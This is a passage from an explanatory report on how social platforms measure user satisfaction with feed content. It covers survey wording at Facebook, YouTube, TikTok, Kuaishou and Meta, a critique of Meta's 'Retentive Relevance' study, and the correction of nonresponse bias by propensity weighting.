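Memory still matters to a platform because people use it to decide what to repeat. According to the 1997 paper, remembered utility is the only kind that people can learn to maximize through experience. Return visits, which some researchers propose as a sign of considered preferences, may therefore reflect how people remember their sessions more than how good those sessions were minute by minute.

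### Asking about a whole session

Cunningham and colleagues report that some platforms ask people about their last session when they open the app again. The answer is a remembered utility, collected hours or days later. This method misses people who quit the app because their last session was bad. YouTube has also asked about the day as a whole, such as whether a person's homepage had too many celebrity videos or too few new topics. A viewer might rate each celebrity video as satisfying and still say there were too many.

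Kahneman and colleagues suggested reducing duration neglect in such answers by asking separately how long an episode lasted and how it felt on average. A platform already logs the length, so it could ask only about the average feeling and multiply the two. For the extended session, a true average of 4.7 times 15 minutes gives the correct total of 70. If the person's answer followed the peak-end rule instead, it would be 4, and the estimate would be 60, the same as for the short session. The method accounts for duration but cannot remove the other distortions of memory. It also works only if the answers have a meaningful zero.

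### The time a session replaces

A perfect record of a session would still leave out what the person might have done instead. Suppose someone scrolls for an hour at a steady +2 per minute, for a total of 120, when an hour's walk would have brought +4 per minute, or 240. Because the hour was pleasant, the person would answer favourably both in the feed and when rating the whole session. Those answers would not show the 120 points lost by not walking. In the model of Kleinberg and colleagues, the walk is the outside option, W.

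Maximizing the sum of a user's utility within an app gives a platform a reason to extend sessions, much as maximizing watch time does. Any minute with utility above zero raises the session's total, so the platform would try to keep people for as long as they were not unhappy. The sum becomes a sensible target only over a fixed period, such as a whole evening, where another hour of scrolling has to replace an hour of something else.

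The alternative is not always as good as a walk. Someone on a delayed train might otherwise stare at the station platform at +1 per minute, in which case the hour of scrolling is a gain of 60. The company running the feed rarely knows what the user would have done instead. Comparing how people feel on average while scrolling and while walking would not show what scrolling replaced, because people tend to pick up their phones when they are tired or waiting, and a walk may not have been available or appealing then. To find out, researchers have to change people's access to the feed and see what they do and how they feel.

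### Measuring the rest of the day

Two methods from well-being research at least record what happens outside the app. One is experience sampling, also known as ecological momentary assessment, in which people report how they feel as they go about their lives. According to the National Research Council's *Measuring Experienced Well-Being* (2013), each person usually carries an electronic device for a week or so that prompts them at various times of day to answer a brief survey. The reports come close to instant utility and depend very little on memory. Asking also may not spoil the experience, since in several of the studies that Kahneman and colleagues review, reporting feelings in real time had little or no effect on later evaluations.

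Experience sampling demands a lot from participants. The 1,889 people in Scharbert and colleagues' four samples provided 131,575 measurements, or about 70 each. The method also records few moments of any one activity. A person who spends one of sixteen waking hours on a feed and answers six prompts a day will be scrolling at only two or three prompts a week. Many phone sessions last less than two minutes and would fall entirely between prompts. Such a panel can help a company learn whether people feel better on days when they use the app less, but it will not produce enough answers about particular videos to train a ranking model.

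The Day Reconstruction Method replaces the prompts with a single questionnaire about the previous day. *A survey method for characterizing daily life experience* (2004) describes how participants systematically reconstruct what they did and how each activity felt, using procedures designed to reduce recall errors. The method doesn't interrupt participants' activities, and it records how long each one lasted, so researchers can weight feelings by time. Reports from 909 employed women closely matched established results from experience sampling.

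That match is evidence that the method gets the general pattern right, such as which activities people enjoy more. It is weaker evidence that any one person recalls a given half-hour correctly. People can reconstruct a commute or a dinner fairly easily, but they are likely to forget most of the times they looked at their phone for a minute. The method therefore suits long evening sessions better than brief, scattered phone checks.

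Kahneman and Krueger (2006), in *Developments in the Measurement of Subjective Well-Being*, proposed a simpler summary for data of this kind, the U-index, which is the share of time a person spends in an unpleasant state. It avoids the question of whether +6 is twice as good as +3, because it requires only a line between pleasant and unpleasant. A platform could use it to detect that a change in ranking had made more of people's time unpleasant. But an hour of scrolling at +2 and a walk at +4 both have a U-index of zero, so the index would not capture the loss in the walk example.

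### Where one experience stops and the next begins

All these methods assume that researchers can divide a life into episodes and measure each one fully. In *Back to Kahneman*, Read doubts both assumptions. A full measure has to include everything a person feels at a moment, whatever the cause. But someone asked at a party how happy they are may report only how much they are enjoying the party. Patients in the colonoscopy studies rated their pain, but they may also have felt fear or hope that the scale did not capture. A viewer who answers a question about a video will probably leave out a growing unease about the time.

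Read objects to cutting life into episodes because each episode affects experience outside it. People look forward to a party and remember it afterwards, and the anticipation and memory are also experiences. An episode could be evaluated on its own only if it would add the same amount of utility to any life, and Read could not think of a clear example. Measuring over a longer period captures more of these effects, but always misses some unless the period covers the person's whole life. Read provisionally concludes that there may be very few situations, or none, in which total utility can determine which option is better.

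This standard is stricter than a platform needs. To choose between two rankings, a platform only has to know which one leaves people better off, so it can ignore any effect the two share. But it often can't ignore spillovers from one item to the next, because the two rankings may contain the same items in a different order, which changes the spillovers.

People might experience a comedy clip at +5 after ordinary posts but at +1 after a report about an earthquake. If the two situations are equally common, a model that ignores what came before will learn a value of +3, which is wrong in both. The earthquake report makes the experience of the clip four points worse, but the survey assigns that loss to the clip, and the report may well receive a good rating. *Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a guide to running experiments on feeds, warns that content shown before or next to a survey question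 can influence the answer.

A satisfaction model can account for some of this if its inputs include the items the person has just watched. Delayed effects are harder to capture, because people answer any question about a repair tutorial long before they find out whether it works.

### What an in-feed answer measures

Li and colleagues cite research on experience sampling to support asking Kuaishou's question during playback. They describe the answer as both a measure of the viewer's immediate experience and a holistic evaluation of the video, which the 1997 theory treats as different things. In experience sampling, people report how they feel at that moment, whatever the reason. Kuaishou asks viewers to judge one video, and a viewer who is tired and lonely can truthfully report being satisfied with it.

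The answer is therefore a brief retrospective judgement of a single item. Memory has little time to distort this judgement, which is an advantage over asking about last week. But the question can appear halfway through a video, so the judgement may cover only the first half. A viewer could then approve of a clip that promises a surprising result but never shows it.

The answer also does not approximate total utility, because it ignores how long the experience lasted. A twenty-second joke and a twenty-minute lecture can each earn one "satisfied". If the predicted chance of that answer is 0.80 for each joke and 0.75 for the lecture, a platform that ranks by this prediction alone will always choose another joke, and it can show sixty jokes in the time the lecture would take. None of the sixty answers would indicate whether the viewer would rather have spent those twenty minutes on the lecture.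 Multiplying each answer by the video's length would raise the lecture's ranking, but it would also reward creators for padding their videos.

In-feed survey answers are more trustworthy for choosing between videos of similar length for the same point in a session. To decide how long people should stay, a platform needs evidence about the whole session and about what they would have done instead.

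## Wording the question and checking what it measures

A platform that asks about single items still has to decide how to word the question. Since 2014, platforms have asked users whether they liked a video, whether a post was worth their time, whether it was good for the world, and how likely they were to come back for more like it. People can give sincere but opposite answers to these questions about the same post, so a satisfaction model's predictions depend on which question it was trained on.

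### What platforms have asked

According to Time, Facebook started paying a handful of users in 2014 to rate their own feeds every day, and the panel later grew to more than 1,000 people. TechRadar's *Here's how Facebook will make your News Feed more 'informative'* describes one of the rating scales, which ran from "really not informative" to "really informative".

Facebook also surveyed ordinary users. *Using Surveys to Better Understand Viral Stories* (Tas and Chiraphadhanakul, 2015) described showing people two stories and asking which they would rather see. If people picked the story that had been ranked lower, the engineers knew that the ranking needed work. Hoaxes drew many comments and reshares, but people said they would rather see other posts, so Facebook began to rank viral posts lower if they lost too many of these comparisons. A few months later, Facebook's *Using Qualitative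 Feedback to Show Relevant Stories* (2016) described a daily survey of tens of thousands of people, who rated stories from one to five stars in answer to "how much did you want to see this story in your News Feed?"

The idea for YouTube's satisfaction surveys came from an engineer, Jim McFadden, who had watched a speech by the novelist David Foster Wallace and realized that nothing in the company's data showed how much he had liked it. He also worried that people felt their evenings of sports highlights and comedy clips were a waste, Arab News reported in 2017. By then YouTube was surveying nearly 10 percent of its users. One version of the survey asked whether a video from the past week had been "one of the best", "great", "about average", "poor" or "one of the worst". By 2021, YouTube was asking users to rate a video from one to five stars and then say why, for example whether a highly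 rated video had been inspirational or meaningful.

Facebook introduced its best-known question, "Is this post worth your time?", in 2019. *Using Surveys to Make News Feed More Personal* (Sethuraman, Vallmitjana and Levin, 2019) explained that the company first used the answers to rank links, then began using them for photos and videos that August. Facebook also asked people to list their closest friends and to say how important a particular group was to them. *Incorporating More Feedback Into News Feed Ranking* (Gupta, 2021) announced tests of whether people found a post inspirational, such as a photo of a national park that leads someone to spend more time in nature.

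*USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes two surveys at TikTok. One asks whether people liked a video they had just watched. The other asks whether the video is suitable for TikTok, and anyone who answers "no" or "only for 18+" then picks a reason from a list that includes sexually suggestive, hateful, violent, spammy and uninteresting. Kuaishou asks "Are you satisfied with this video?", and viewers can choose "satisfied", "dissatisfied" or "uncertain". Li and colleagues added "uncertain" so that viewers without a clear opinion would not have to invent one.

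Meta asks viewers of Facebook Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) explains that a match involves mood, audio and production style as well as topic. The company's earlier rules for guessing interests had a precision of 48.3 percent, so according to viewers, more than half of the videos the rules identified as matches were not.

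### Five kinds of answer

These questions ask for at least five different things. The table sorts the main examples and adds a few that Cunningham and colleagues collected.

| What the question asks for | Examples |
|---|---|
| A feeling | TikTok: did you like this video? Instagram: was this reel entertaining or funny? |
| A judgement of value | Facebook: worth your time? YouTube: one to five stars. Kuaishou: satisfied? Reels: does it match your interests? |
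| A wish to see it, or more like it | Facebook: which of these two stories would you rather see? Do you want more or fewer posts like this? |
| A forecast of one's own behaviour | Meta: how likely are you to return for more posts like this? |
| A moral opinion | Facebook: is this post good or bad for the world? TikTok: is this video suitable for the platform? |

Some of these placements are debatable. For instance, a viewer might call a post "inspirational" because it gave them a feeling or because they think it is worthwhile.

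Suppose someone watches a video on how to dispute a hospital bill. It is dull and reminds them of a stressful week, so they would report feeling bad. Their bill is now settled, so they neither want nor expect to watch more videos like it. But they would say it was well worth their time and good for the world. The same person might find a prank clip funny, want more like it and expect to watch them, while admitting that it was barely worth watching and that the world would be better without it. A platform that ranked by judgements of value or by moral opinions would put the hospital video first, while one that ranked by feelings, wishes or forecasts would put the prank first.

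Only the first row of the table comes close to a measure of pleasure, but even there people rate the video, and none of these platforms asks "How do you feel right now?" Li and colleagues appeal to experienced utility and distinguish their question from questions about interests, which they take to reflect long-term tastes, and from questions about values, which reflect attitudes. But satisfaction depends on what someone expected and on how they felt. A viewer can be satisfied with a tedious but accurate explanation of a tax form, or dissatisfied with a funny video that was less funny than the last one.

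A platform may still have good reason to ask for a considered judgement instead of a feeling, as the experiment by Allcott and colleagues suggested. Someone who thinks such judgements should count can defend the "worth your time" question on that basis, but not as a measure of experienced utility, because a person may sincerely say that a miserable hour was worth it.

### How wording changes the answers

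Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe found it hard to get any answers other than 4 and 5 on five-point scales. They blamed questions that set too low a standard. Most people will agree that a thirty-second video was worth their time, whether they thought it was fine or wonderful. If everyone thought two videos were worth watching, but 20 of 100 viewers loved the first and 80 of 100 loved the second, the videos get identical scores and a model can't learn from those scores which is better.

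One remedy is to make the top of the scale harder to reach. A YouTube survey from 2018 offered "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". This helps separate good videos from excellent ones, but four of the five options are favourable, so the share of favourable answers no longer means much. A boring video and a distressing one would both be rated "not good". The scale also has no neutral point, which Kahneman and colleagues' theory requires for adding up the moments of an episode.

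YouTube's "one of the best" question has another limitation: it asks people to compare a video with others they have watched. After a dull week, a mediocre video can be one of the best. If every recommendation improved by the same amount, people's answers might hardly change. Such a question is useful for ranking videos but poor for measuring whether the whole feed has improved.

Answers can also depend on whose reaction the question is about. Workshop participants often got significantly different answers when they asked users whether a post made them angry and when they asked whether it would anger people in general. The workshop paper does not give the size of the difference. Survey researchers have long used the second, indirect form because people may be reluctant to admit their own reactions, but it also requires respondents to guess how others would react. Someone who enjoys an insulting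 post about a rival football club may feel no anger but correctly predict that the club's supporters will. A platform that wants to measure its users' own experience therefore needs the direct question, even though some people will answer it less honestly.

Questions about "posts like this" do not specify how the posts should be alike. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of someone who likes a picture of a celebrity at the Grammys. The person might care about the ceremony, the singer or the dress. A "yes" to more posts like it does not show which, so the ranking model has to infer this from other data.

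How engineers turn answers into training data matters as much as the wording. Yu and colleagues train TikTok's satisfaction model to recognize "I don't like it" and treat the other two answers as the same. Suppose one video gets 60 "like", 30 "neither" and 10 "don't like" answers, and another gets 20, 70 and 10. A model trained this way would rate them equally, because 10 percent of respondents disliked each. That suits TikTok's aim of reducing bad experiences, but it would not suit a platform looking for videos that people love.

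### Checking a question against behaviour

A question is valid if it measures what researchers intend it to measure. TikTok and Kuaishou both checked their questions mainly against information they already had. Yu and colleagues report that the share of "like" answers correlates strongly with the number of people who use TikTok each day, and that the suitability survey's results correlate strongly with the findings of the company's trust-and-safety monitoring. They do not give figures for either correlation.

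Li and colleagues compared Kuaishou users' behavior on videos they had rated to the same users' average behavior. Users who answered "dissatisfied" engaged less than usual with those videos, and users who answered "satisfied" engaged more. Li and colleagues take this as evidence of convergent validity, the agreement between measures that should be related.

The check rules out the worst case, in which people tap at random to get rid of the question. But Kuaishou introduced the survey because it considered clicks and watch time noisy and biased. Agreement with those signals cannot show that the survey is right when it contradicts them, and it changes the ranking only when it contradicts them. If satisfaction and watch time agree on 80 videos out of 100, this kind of validation study will give a good result even if the survey is wrong about the other 20, which are the ones that determine its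 usefulness.

### Meta's "Retentive Relevance" study

In *Retentive Relevance* (2026), Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, all at Meta, published the most detailed validation so far of an in-feed question. They wanted a question about a single video that would predict whether a person returns to the platform, so they asked people how likely they were to return "to view more posts like this". The five answers ran from "very likely" to "very unlikely". The idea came from a psychological theory that people's intentions strongly predict what they do.

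The researchers first held half-hour interviews with eight people in the United States, half of them active users and half infrequent ones. The interviewees thought aloud while answering and explained what the question meant to them, which video they had in mind, how they chose a rating and whether the options were easy to use. The researchers report that participants could tell the new question from two others with 87.5 percent accuracy, or seven of the eight. Interviews like these are good for finding confusing words, but with only eight people, the share of all users who understand the question could plausibly be anywhere from about half to nearly all. The interviews also did not test how well the translations worked in the other countries where Meta used the question.

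The main survey ran in 18 countries from December 2024 to January 2025. Meta showed each question separately, directly after a video, with a replayable thumbnail. It chose the videos at random, including ones that people had skipped. Random selection kept the survey from covering only videos that held people's attention, but someone who skipped after a second has little basis for judging whether a video was worth their time. The return question received 63,708 answers, "Was this video worth your time?" received 76,263 and the interest-match question received 58,872. The researchers weighted the answers to correct for differences between people who responded and those who did not.

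Bakhshi and colleagues then averaged each person's answers within a type of content and compared the averages across questions. Answers to the return question correlated at 0.63 with "worth your time" and at 0.58 with interest match. The correlation with "worth your time" was higher for videos about learning, motivation or do-it-yourself projects (0.69), and the correlation with interest match was higher for videos about celebrities, technology or fashion (0.65). The three questions therefore overlap but are not interchangeable.

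The 2025 preprint of *Retentive Relevance* gave the correlation of 0.63 a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.71 to 0.75, and the correlation of 0.58 an interval of 0.66 to 0.70. Both intervals are impossible because they exclude their own estimates. The published paper keeps the correlations and changes the intervals to 0.61 to 0.65 and 0.56 to 0.60, without explaining the error. By the usual formula, intervals of that width imply only about 3,500 to 4,200 pairs of averages. Presumably few people had answered two of the questions, so the correlations describe a small part of the sample.

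The researchers also found that answers to the return question shared little information with likes, comments and other engagement, and took this to mean that the question adds something new. It may, but random answers would also share little information with engagement, so the question needed a further test.

### Predicting who comes back the next day

The researchers trained a model to predict whether each person would return the next day. They counted someone as having returned if the person watched more videos than the least active 5 percent of active users, a threshold meant to exclude accidental visits. The baseline model's inputs were the person's activity over the past 28 days and on the same day, what they did with the video, the video's topic, and their age group and time on the platform. The researchers then added the answer to one survey question at a time.

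The table shows each model's accuracy, followed by its AUC. The AUC is the probability that, given one random person who returned and one who did not, the model gives the higher score to the one who returned. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy, all users | AUC, all users | Accuracy, users with little history | AUC, users with little history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No survey answer | 78.0% | 0.830 | 73.0% | 0.630 |
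| With likelihood of return | 83.0% | 0.860 | 76.0% | 0.700 |
| With "worth your time" | 78.0% | 0.828 | 73.2% | 0.632 |
| With interest match | 78.2% | 0.838 | 73.1% | 0.635 |

The return question clearly improved the predictions. "Worth your time" and interest match produced no statistically significant improvement. Among people with little history, a "very likely" answer raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

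This is a large effect for an answer about one video, given that a person may see dozens in a day. A likely explanation is that much of the answer is about the person. People know whether they open the app every morning, are about to go on holiday or are thinking of deleting their account. Someone with a firm habit can truthfully answer "very likely" after a mediocre video. This would also explain why the answer improved AUC most for people whose habits the model had no data on.

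Meta could check this by asking some people a question that doesn't mention a video, such as "How likely are you to open this app tomorrow?" If that question predicted return just as well, the original question's predictive success would not be evidence that it measures the value of a video. The paper doesn't report such a comparison. It also gives a single baseline for all three questions, although Meta collected the answers to each one separately, so differences between the groups of respondents could explain part of the gap.

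### The boost and demotion rule

Bakhshi and colleagues went on to use the question in ranking. They trained a simple model to predict a favourable answer, counting "likely" and "very likely" as favourable and the two "unlikely" answers as unfavourable. They left out the neutral answers because including them made the model worse. If p is the predicted probability of a favourable answer, the new ranking score is:

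- the old score plus a fixed bonus α, if p is above 0.76
- the old score minus β × (0.38 − p), if p is below 0.38
- the old score unchanged, if p is in between

The engineers choose the constants α and β. If β is 0.5, a video with p = 0.30 loses 0.04 points and one with p = 0.10 loses 0.14. A video at 0.77 gets the whole bonus, while one at 0.75 gets nothing. The researchers set the upper threshold so that about 80 percent of the videos above it would get a favourable answer. For the lower threshold they accepted 60 percent accuracy, so about two in five of the videos it demotes would have received a favourable answer.

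In a 14-day experiment on a large social media platform, the rule had these effects:

| Measure | Change | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | 0.004 to 0.056 |
| Communication activity | +0.052% | 0.013 to 0.091 |
| Rate of likes | +0.169% | 0.069 to 0.269 |
| Rate of skips | −0.188% | −0.273 to −0.103 |
| Content that users reported | −1.36% | −1.47 to −1.25 |
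| Negative feedback overall | −1.527% | −1.622 to −1.432 |
| Clicks on "not interested" | −2.6% | −3.9 to −1.3 |

Sessions per user is a count, so these figures are presumably relative changes, although the paper calls them percentage points. If so, the rule produced about three extra sessions for every 10,000. This could be worth a lot of money on a platform with a billion users, but it is tiny for any one user. The decline in complaints was much larger and is better evidence that people were seeing less of what they disliked. The demotions may have contributed more to that decline than the bonuses did, but the experiment did not test them separately.

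People skipped and complained a little less in the experiment, but none of the reported measures came from asking them about their experience, so the results don't show whether they felt better or thought their time was better spent. Meta did report survey answers when it tested ranking by interest match on Facebook Reels, and the number of high ratings rose by 5.4 percent.

### When return visits pick the question

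If a company tests ten survey questions and keeps the one that best predicts return visits, that question might also measure experience well, but nothing in the procedure makes that likely. If people kept returning to a feed they regretted using, the company would drop a question that measured their regret, because it would predict return visits poorly, and keep one that measured the strength of their habit.

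In Meta's comparison, "worth your time" would have been among the questions dropped. It may have failed to predict return because one worthwhile video among dozens should hardly affect whether someone opens an app the next day. Another possible explanation is that people often return to things they do not consider worth their time, which was the reason for surveying them. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations, and neither implies that "worth your time" is a bad measure of value.

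The prediction test may not even be a good guide to retention. Interest match also failed the test, but Meta reports that every use of its interest-match model in the Reels ranking improved the company's main retention measure. Answers to a question can be poor predictors of which people will return and still help a ranking system choose videos that make people return slightly more often.

Meta said it measured interest match because more relevant recommendations encourage people to come back more often. That is a legitimate goal, but if a company chooses a survey question because it predicts return visits, the question serves retention, even if it is worded to ask about the user's experience. The company would need separate evidence to claim that the question also serves the user.

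### Whether coming back is a considered verdict

A defender of Meta's approach could reply that returning reflects a user's considered judgment, because people decide to return when they are away from the pull of the last clip. Returning also takes time, whereas answering a survey takes almost none.

Two long experiments support this reply. Facebook gave a random group of users a feed with fewer penalties for low-quality content, chiefly clickbait and pages full of advertisements. After a month, according to Cunningham and colleagues, these users were more active by most measures and viewed about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years they were less active than everyone else. When YouTube demoted videos it classified as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks but had recovered and risen within three months. In both cases, low-quality content increased use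 at first but reduced it later.

The same experiments undermine Meta's version of the criterion. A two-week test would have ended before either reversal, and next-day return covers an even shorter period. Bakhshi and colleagues acknowledge in the published paper that their results do not establish effects on longer-run user value, although its title still includes "Long-Term User Value". Next-day return also depends heavily on habit, such as checking the phone on waking.

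Even when a user returns after full deliberation, the return shows only that using the app is better than not using it. In the invented examples that illustrated the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, one feed gave its user 10 units of welfare per session and another gave 1. The user would keep returning to both, so a company that counted only return visits would see no difference between them.

Return visits and stated opinions can also conflict. In 2020, Facebook asked users whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world" and trained a model to demote posts that people would call bad. Gruber (2020) quotes a New York Times report that early tests reduced the visibility of objectionable posts but also lowered the number of times people opened Facebook. A person may enjoy gossip, come back for it and sincerely think that the world has too much of it, so the users were not necessarily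 inconsistent. But a company that judges such a change by return visits alone gives users' stated opinions no weight.

Retention and survey answers sometimes both favour content that the company would rather not show. Tom Cunningham, the first author of the workshop paper and a former Facebook researcher, argues in *Ranking by Engagement* that nudity, bad language and partisan attacks often increase retention, and that platforms that asked users about such content were often disappointed to find fairly positive attitudes. A company's dislike of a post does not prove that its users would be better off without it.

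Long-run return visits are therefore reasonable evidence that people get something from a platform, and they help identify content that people tire of. But they are a poor standard for choosing a survey question. If return visits really measured users' judgment of the platform, a company could count them directly, and the survey would only be a faster way to forecast them.

### Choosing a question to match misinformation measures

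Besides retention, companies have used other criteria to choose questions. Multiple platforms at the workshop had experimented with wording to find questions whose answers matched their existing quality measures. Citing a 2023 piece by Cunningham, Cunningham and colleagues also report that former Facebook employees claim the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. An internal Facebook document from 2020 is consistent with this claim, describing the question as meant to "support demotion models that would reduce unwanted negative experiences".

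A company has a motive for choosing a question in this way. If it demotes a political post because its own staff consider the post misleading, it faces accusations of bias, but if users called the post bad for the world, it can say that it is following their wishes. The workshop paper points out that a company could search for an innocuous question to justify a controversial intervention. Cunningham similarly observes that platforms prefer to target sensitive content through correlated measures that they can defend by appealing to what users want.

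Checking a question against expert labels makes sense if the purpose is to find misinformation, and users' answers can help with that. In a 15-day test at Facebook in 2020, ranking political posts partly by predicted answers to the "worth your time" question reduced views of misinformation by 12 percent. But a company that picks a question because the answers agree with the labels should not present those answers as independent support for the labels, since it would have used a different question if users had disagreed.

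YouTube has been more open about this conflict. Its executives conceded in 2017 that people may report great satisfaction with a video claiming that the moon landing was a hoax. In 2021 YouTube explained that it relied on human evaluators to identify such videos and would not recommend them widely, even to people who said they were very satisfied with them. It kept the satisfaction question as a measure of satisfaction and decided separately when to overrule the answers, so critics can at least see where the company's judgement replaced the user's.

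### A test closer to experience

A platform that wants a question about experience should check the answers against another report of it. It could recruit a panel, randomly give each member one of several item-level questions during a session, and ask that evening how they felt about the session and whether they regretted it. The best question would be the one whose average answer over a session came closest to the later report. The platform should compare different sessions of the same person, so that generally cheerful people do not make every question look good.

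The check would be imperfect, because the evening report is a memory and people tend to neglect how long an episode lasted. A platform could also ask some panel members how they felt during the session, to find out which questions matched their feelings at the time and which matched their later memory. The session surveys that some platforms already run can't replace a panel, because few users answer any one question. A platform would rarely get both an item-level answer and a session rating from the same person. Bakhshi and colleagues mention session-level surveys only as future work, and neither TikTok's paper nor Kuaishou's compares item-level answers with later reports of how a session felt.

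## Drawing the sample and correcting for people who do not answer

Most people never answer a platform's survey questions. At the rates Li and colleagues report for Kuaishou, a million views lead to about 5,000 questions and fewer than 100 answers.

With 100 answers from a perfectly random sample, a platform could estimate the share of satisfied viewers to within about ten percentage points. With 10,000 answers it could get within one point. But extra answers reduce only random error. If satisfied viewers answer more readily than others, the estimate will be too high however many answers come in. This is nonresponse bias, and Duan, Weng and colleagues (2019), in *Scalable Online Survey Framework*, give a formula for it, based on their work at the professional network LinkedIn. If r is the response rate, then

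error = (1 − r) × (average among people who answer − average among people who don't)

At a response rate of 2 percent, the first factor is 0.98, so the estimate is off by almost the whole difference between the two groups. Doubling the response rate lowers the factor only to 0.96.

Platforms are reluctant to survey users more often because surveys interrupt them. LinkedIn ran experiments that showed surveys to some members and not others, and the surveys consistently lowered its business metrics in the short term. The effect later disappeared, as long as members had enough time between surveys.

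### Which views trigger a question

Kuaishou surveys only viewers who have watched a video for a while, whereas Bakhshi and colleagues at Meta asked about randomly chosen videos, including skipped ones. The two rules can rank the same videos differently, for example if nobody who swipes away early is satisfied.

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| People shown the video | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Stay long enough to be asked at Kuaishou | 400 | 900 |
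| Satisfied | 320 | 630 |
| Share satisfied, asking only those who stay | 80% | 70% |
| Share satisfied, asking at random | 32% | 63% |

Both percentages for each video are correct, but they measure different things. A ranking system has to choose a video before the person stays or leaves. If it learns only from people who stayed, it should multiply the predicted chance of satisfaction by the predicted chance of staying, which for video A gives 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32. Otherwise it will favour videos that a few people like and everyone else abandons.

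A platform also has to decide whether to sample views or people. Suppose 100 heavy users watch 200 videos a day each and 900 light users watch 10 each. The heavy users are a tenth of the people but account for 69 percent of the views. If they are satisfied with 80 percent of what they watch and the light users with 40 percent, a random sample of views gives a satisfaction rate of 68 percent, while the average person is satisfied with only 44 percent of what they watch. The per-view rate suits a company that wants to know how satisfying its average view is, but the per-person rate is the right one for measuring how well the feed serves its users. A company that tracks only the per-view rate could make the feed worse for most people without noticing.

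Duan and colleagues ran into the same problem with surveys that follow a particular action, such as a search. Suppose LinkedIn surveys a fixed fraction f of the members who searched the day before. A member who searches on n days of the month then gets at least one survey with probability

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ, which is roughly n × f when f is small.

If 1 percent of each day's searchers are sampled, someone who searches on twenty days in a month has an 18 percent chance of being surveyed, while someone who searches on one day has a 1 percent chance. LinkedIn corrected this by counting only a member's first search each month, which gives everyone who searches the same chance. But active members search early in the month, so most of the surveys go out in the first few days, and an outage that week could distort the month's results.

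Rest periods between surveys can bias the sample the other way, toward light users. LinkedIn did not send a member the same email survey twice within 90 days. With simple random sampling, heavy users would be picked early and become ineligible, which would leave too many light users in the pool. LinkedIn therefore divided its members at random into many groups and surveyed one group a day in rotation, so that each group's rest period was over by its next turn.

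A survey shown inside an app cannot reach people who have stopped opening it. If 60 of 100 users are satisfied and ten of the dissatisfied ones leave, the satisfied share of those who remain rises to 67 percent, although nobody is happier. When LinkedIn compared its old mobile app with a new one, it defined the population as everyone who had used either app in the previous six months, including people who never upgraded. But it could ask about the new app only among people who had installed it, so it had to estimate how everyone else would have answered from the responses of members with similar traits.

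Survey data can also be missing for some items, because people can rate only what the ranking system has shown them. If the system never recommends a documentary to sports fans, the survey gets no answers about it from them.

### Weighting answers by the chance of getting them

A platform's software decides who gets a question, so the platform knows how likely each person was to be asked, but it has to estimate how likely they were to answer. Survey statisticians have long corrected for differences in these probabilities with inverse propensity weighting, which counts each answer in proportion to one divided by the probability that the person was asked and answered. Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues applied the method to ratings in recommender systems in *Recommendations as Treatments* (2016).

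Suppose a platform asks N people. Let yᵢ be 1 if person i is satisfied and 0 if not, let Oᵢ be 1 if the person answers and 0 if not, and let pᵢ be the probability that the person answers, called the propensity. The weighted estimate of the share satisfied is

(1/N) × sum over everyone asked of Oᵢ × yᵢ / pᵢ

People who don't answer contribute zero, so the platform does not need to know their yᵢ. Since Oᵢ equals 1 with probability pᵢ, each person's expected contribution is pᵢ × yᵢ / pᵢ = yᵢ, so on average the sum gives the true share. For example, a respondent who had a 1 in 50 chance of answering stands in for 50 similar people.

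Take a survey of 5,000 heavy users and 5,000 light users, again with invented numbers.

| | Heavy users | Light users | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked | 5,000 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| Truly satisfied | 4,000 (80%) | 2,000 (40%) | 6,000 (60%) |
| Response rate | 3% | 1% | 2% |
| Answers | 150 | 50 | 200 |
| "Satisfied" answers | 120 | 20 | 140 (70%) |
| Weight per answer | 33.3 | 100 | |
| Weighted "satisfied" answers | 4,000 | 2,000 | 6,000 (60%) |

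The raw figure is 70 percent because three quarters of the answers come from heavy users. Weighting the two groups by their true sizes gives the correct figure of 60 percent.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. By a standard formula, these 200 weighted answers are only as precise as 150 unweighted ones. The loss can be far larger when some propensities are tiny. A single answer from a person with a 0.02 percent chance of answering would get a weight of 5,000, as much as all 150 heavy users together. Platforms therefore often cap the weights, which is called clipping. In the example, a cap of 60 would give an estimate of 65 percent, which would vary less from sample to sample but keep half of the bias.

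Estimated propensities can also be wrong. If the platform estimated that light users answer 2 percent of the time, it would give each of them a weight of 50 and, after dividing by the total weight, arrive at 67 percent. Schnabel and colleagues found in simulations that even rough estimates of the propensities did no worse than ignoring the problem, and usually did much better. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) still describes accuracy as the method's main practical difficulty. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) addresses this by blending each estimated propensity with a general one. If the general rate is 2 percent and makes up a fifth of the blend, a propensity of 0.02 percent becomes 0.42 percent and the weight falls from 5,000 to about 240. Both papers concern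 recommendation data in general, not surveys.

### Google's 2020 study

In *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias*, Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues at Google (2020) were, as far as they knew, the first to use these weights to correct for survey nonresponse in a recommender. They studied a large, unnamed commercial system that showed surveys uniformly to all users and asked them to rate something they had recently watched, read or otherwise used. Users answered about 2 percent of the surveys, and surveys with higher satisfaction scores had higher response rates.

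People who ignore a survey leave no score, so the researchers must have compared groups of surveys by an average or predicted score. The paper does not explain how they did this. The comparison therefore shows that more satisfied groups answer more often, as the heavy users do in the example above, but not whether the satisfied members of a group answer more often than its other members.

The researchers built a single neural network with two outputs, or heads. The network takes in features of the user (such as favourite topics and length of history), the item (such as its age and popularity) and the context (such as the device and time of day). One head predicts the rating and trains only on surveys that people answered. The other predicts whether the person will answer and trains on every survey shown. The second head supplies the weights for the first:

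rating loss = sum over answered surveys of (error in the predicted rating) / (predicted chance of an answer)

An error about someone who rarely answers surveys adds more to the training loss than an equal error about someone who answers often. The network's two heads share most of their inputs and train at the same time.

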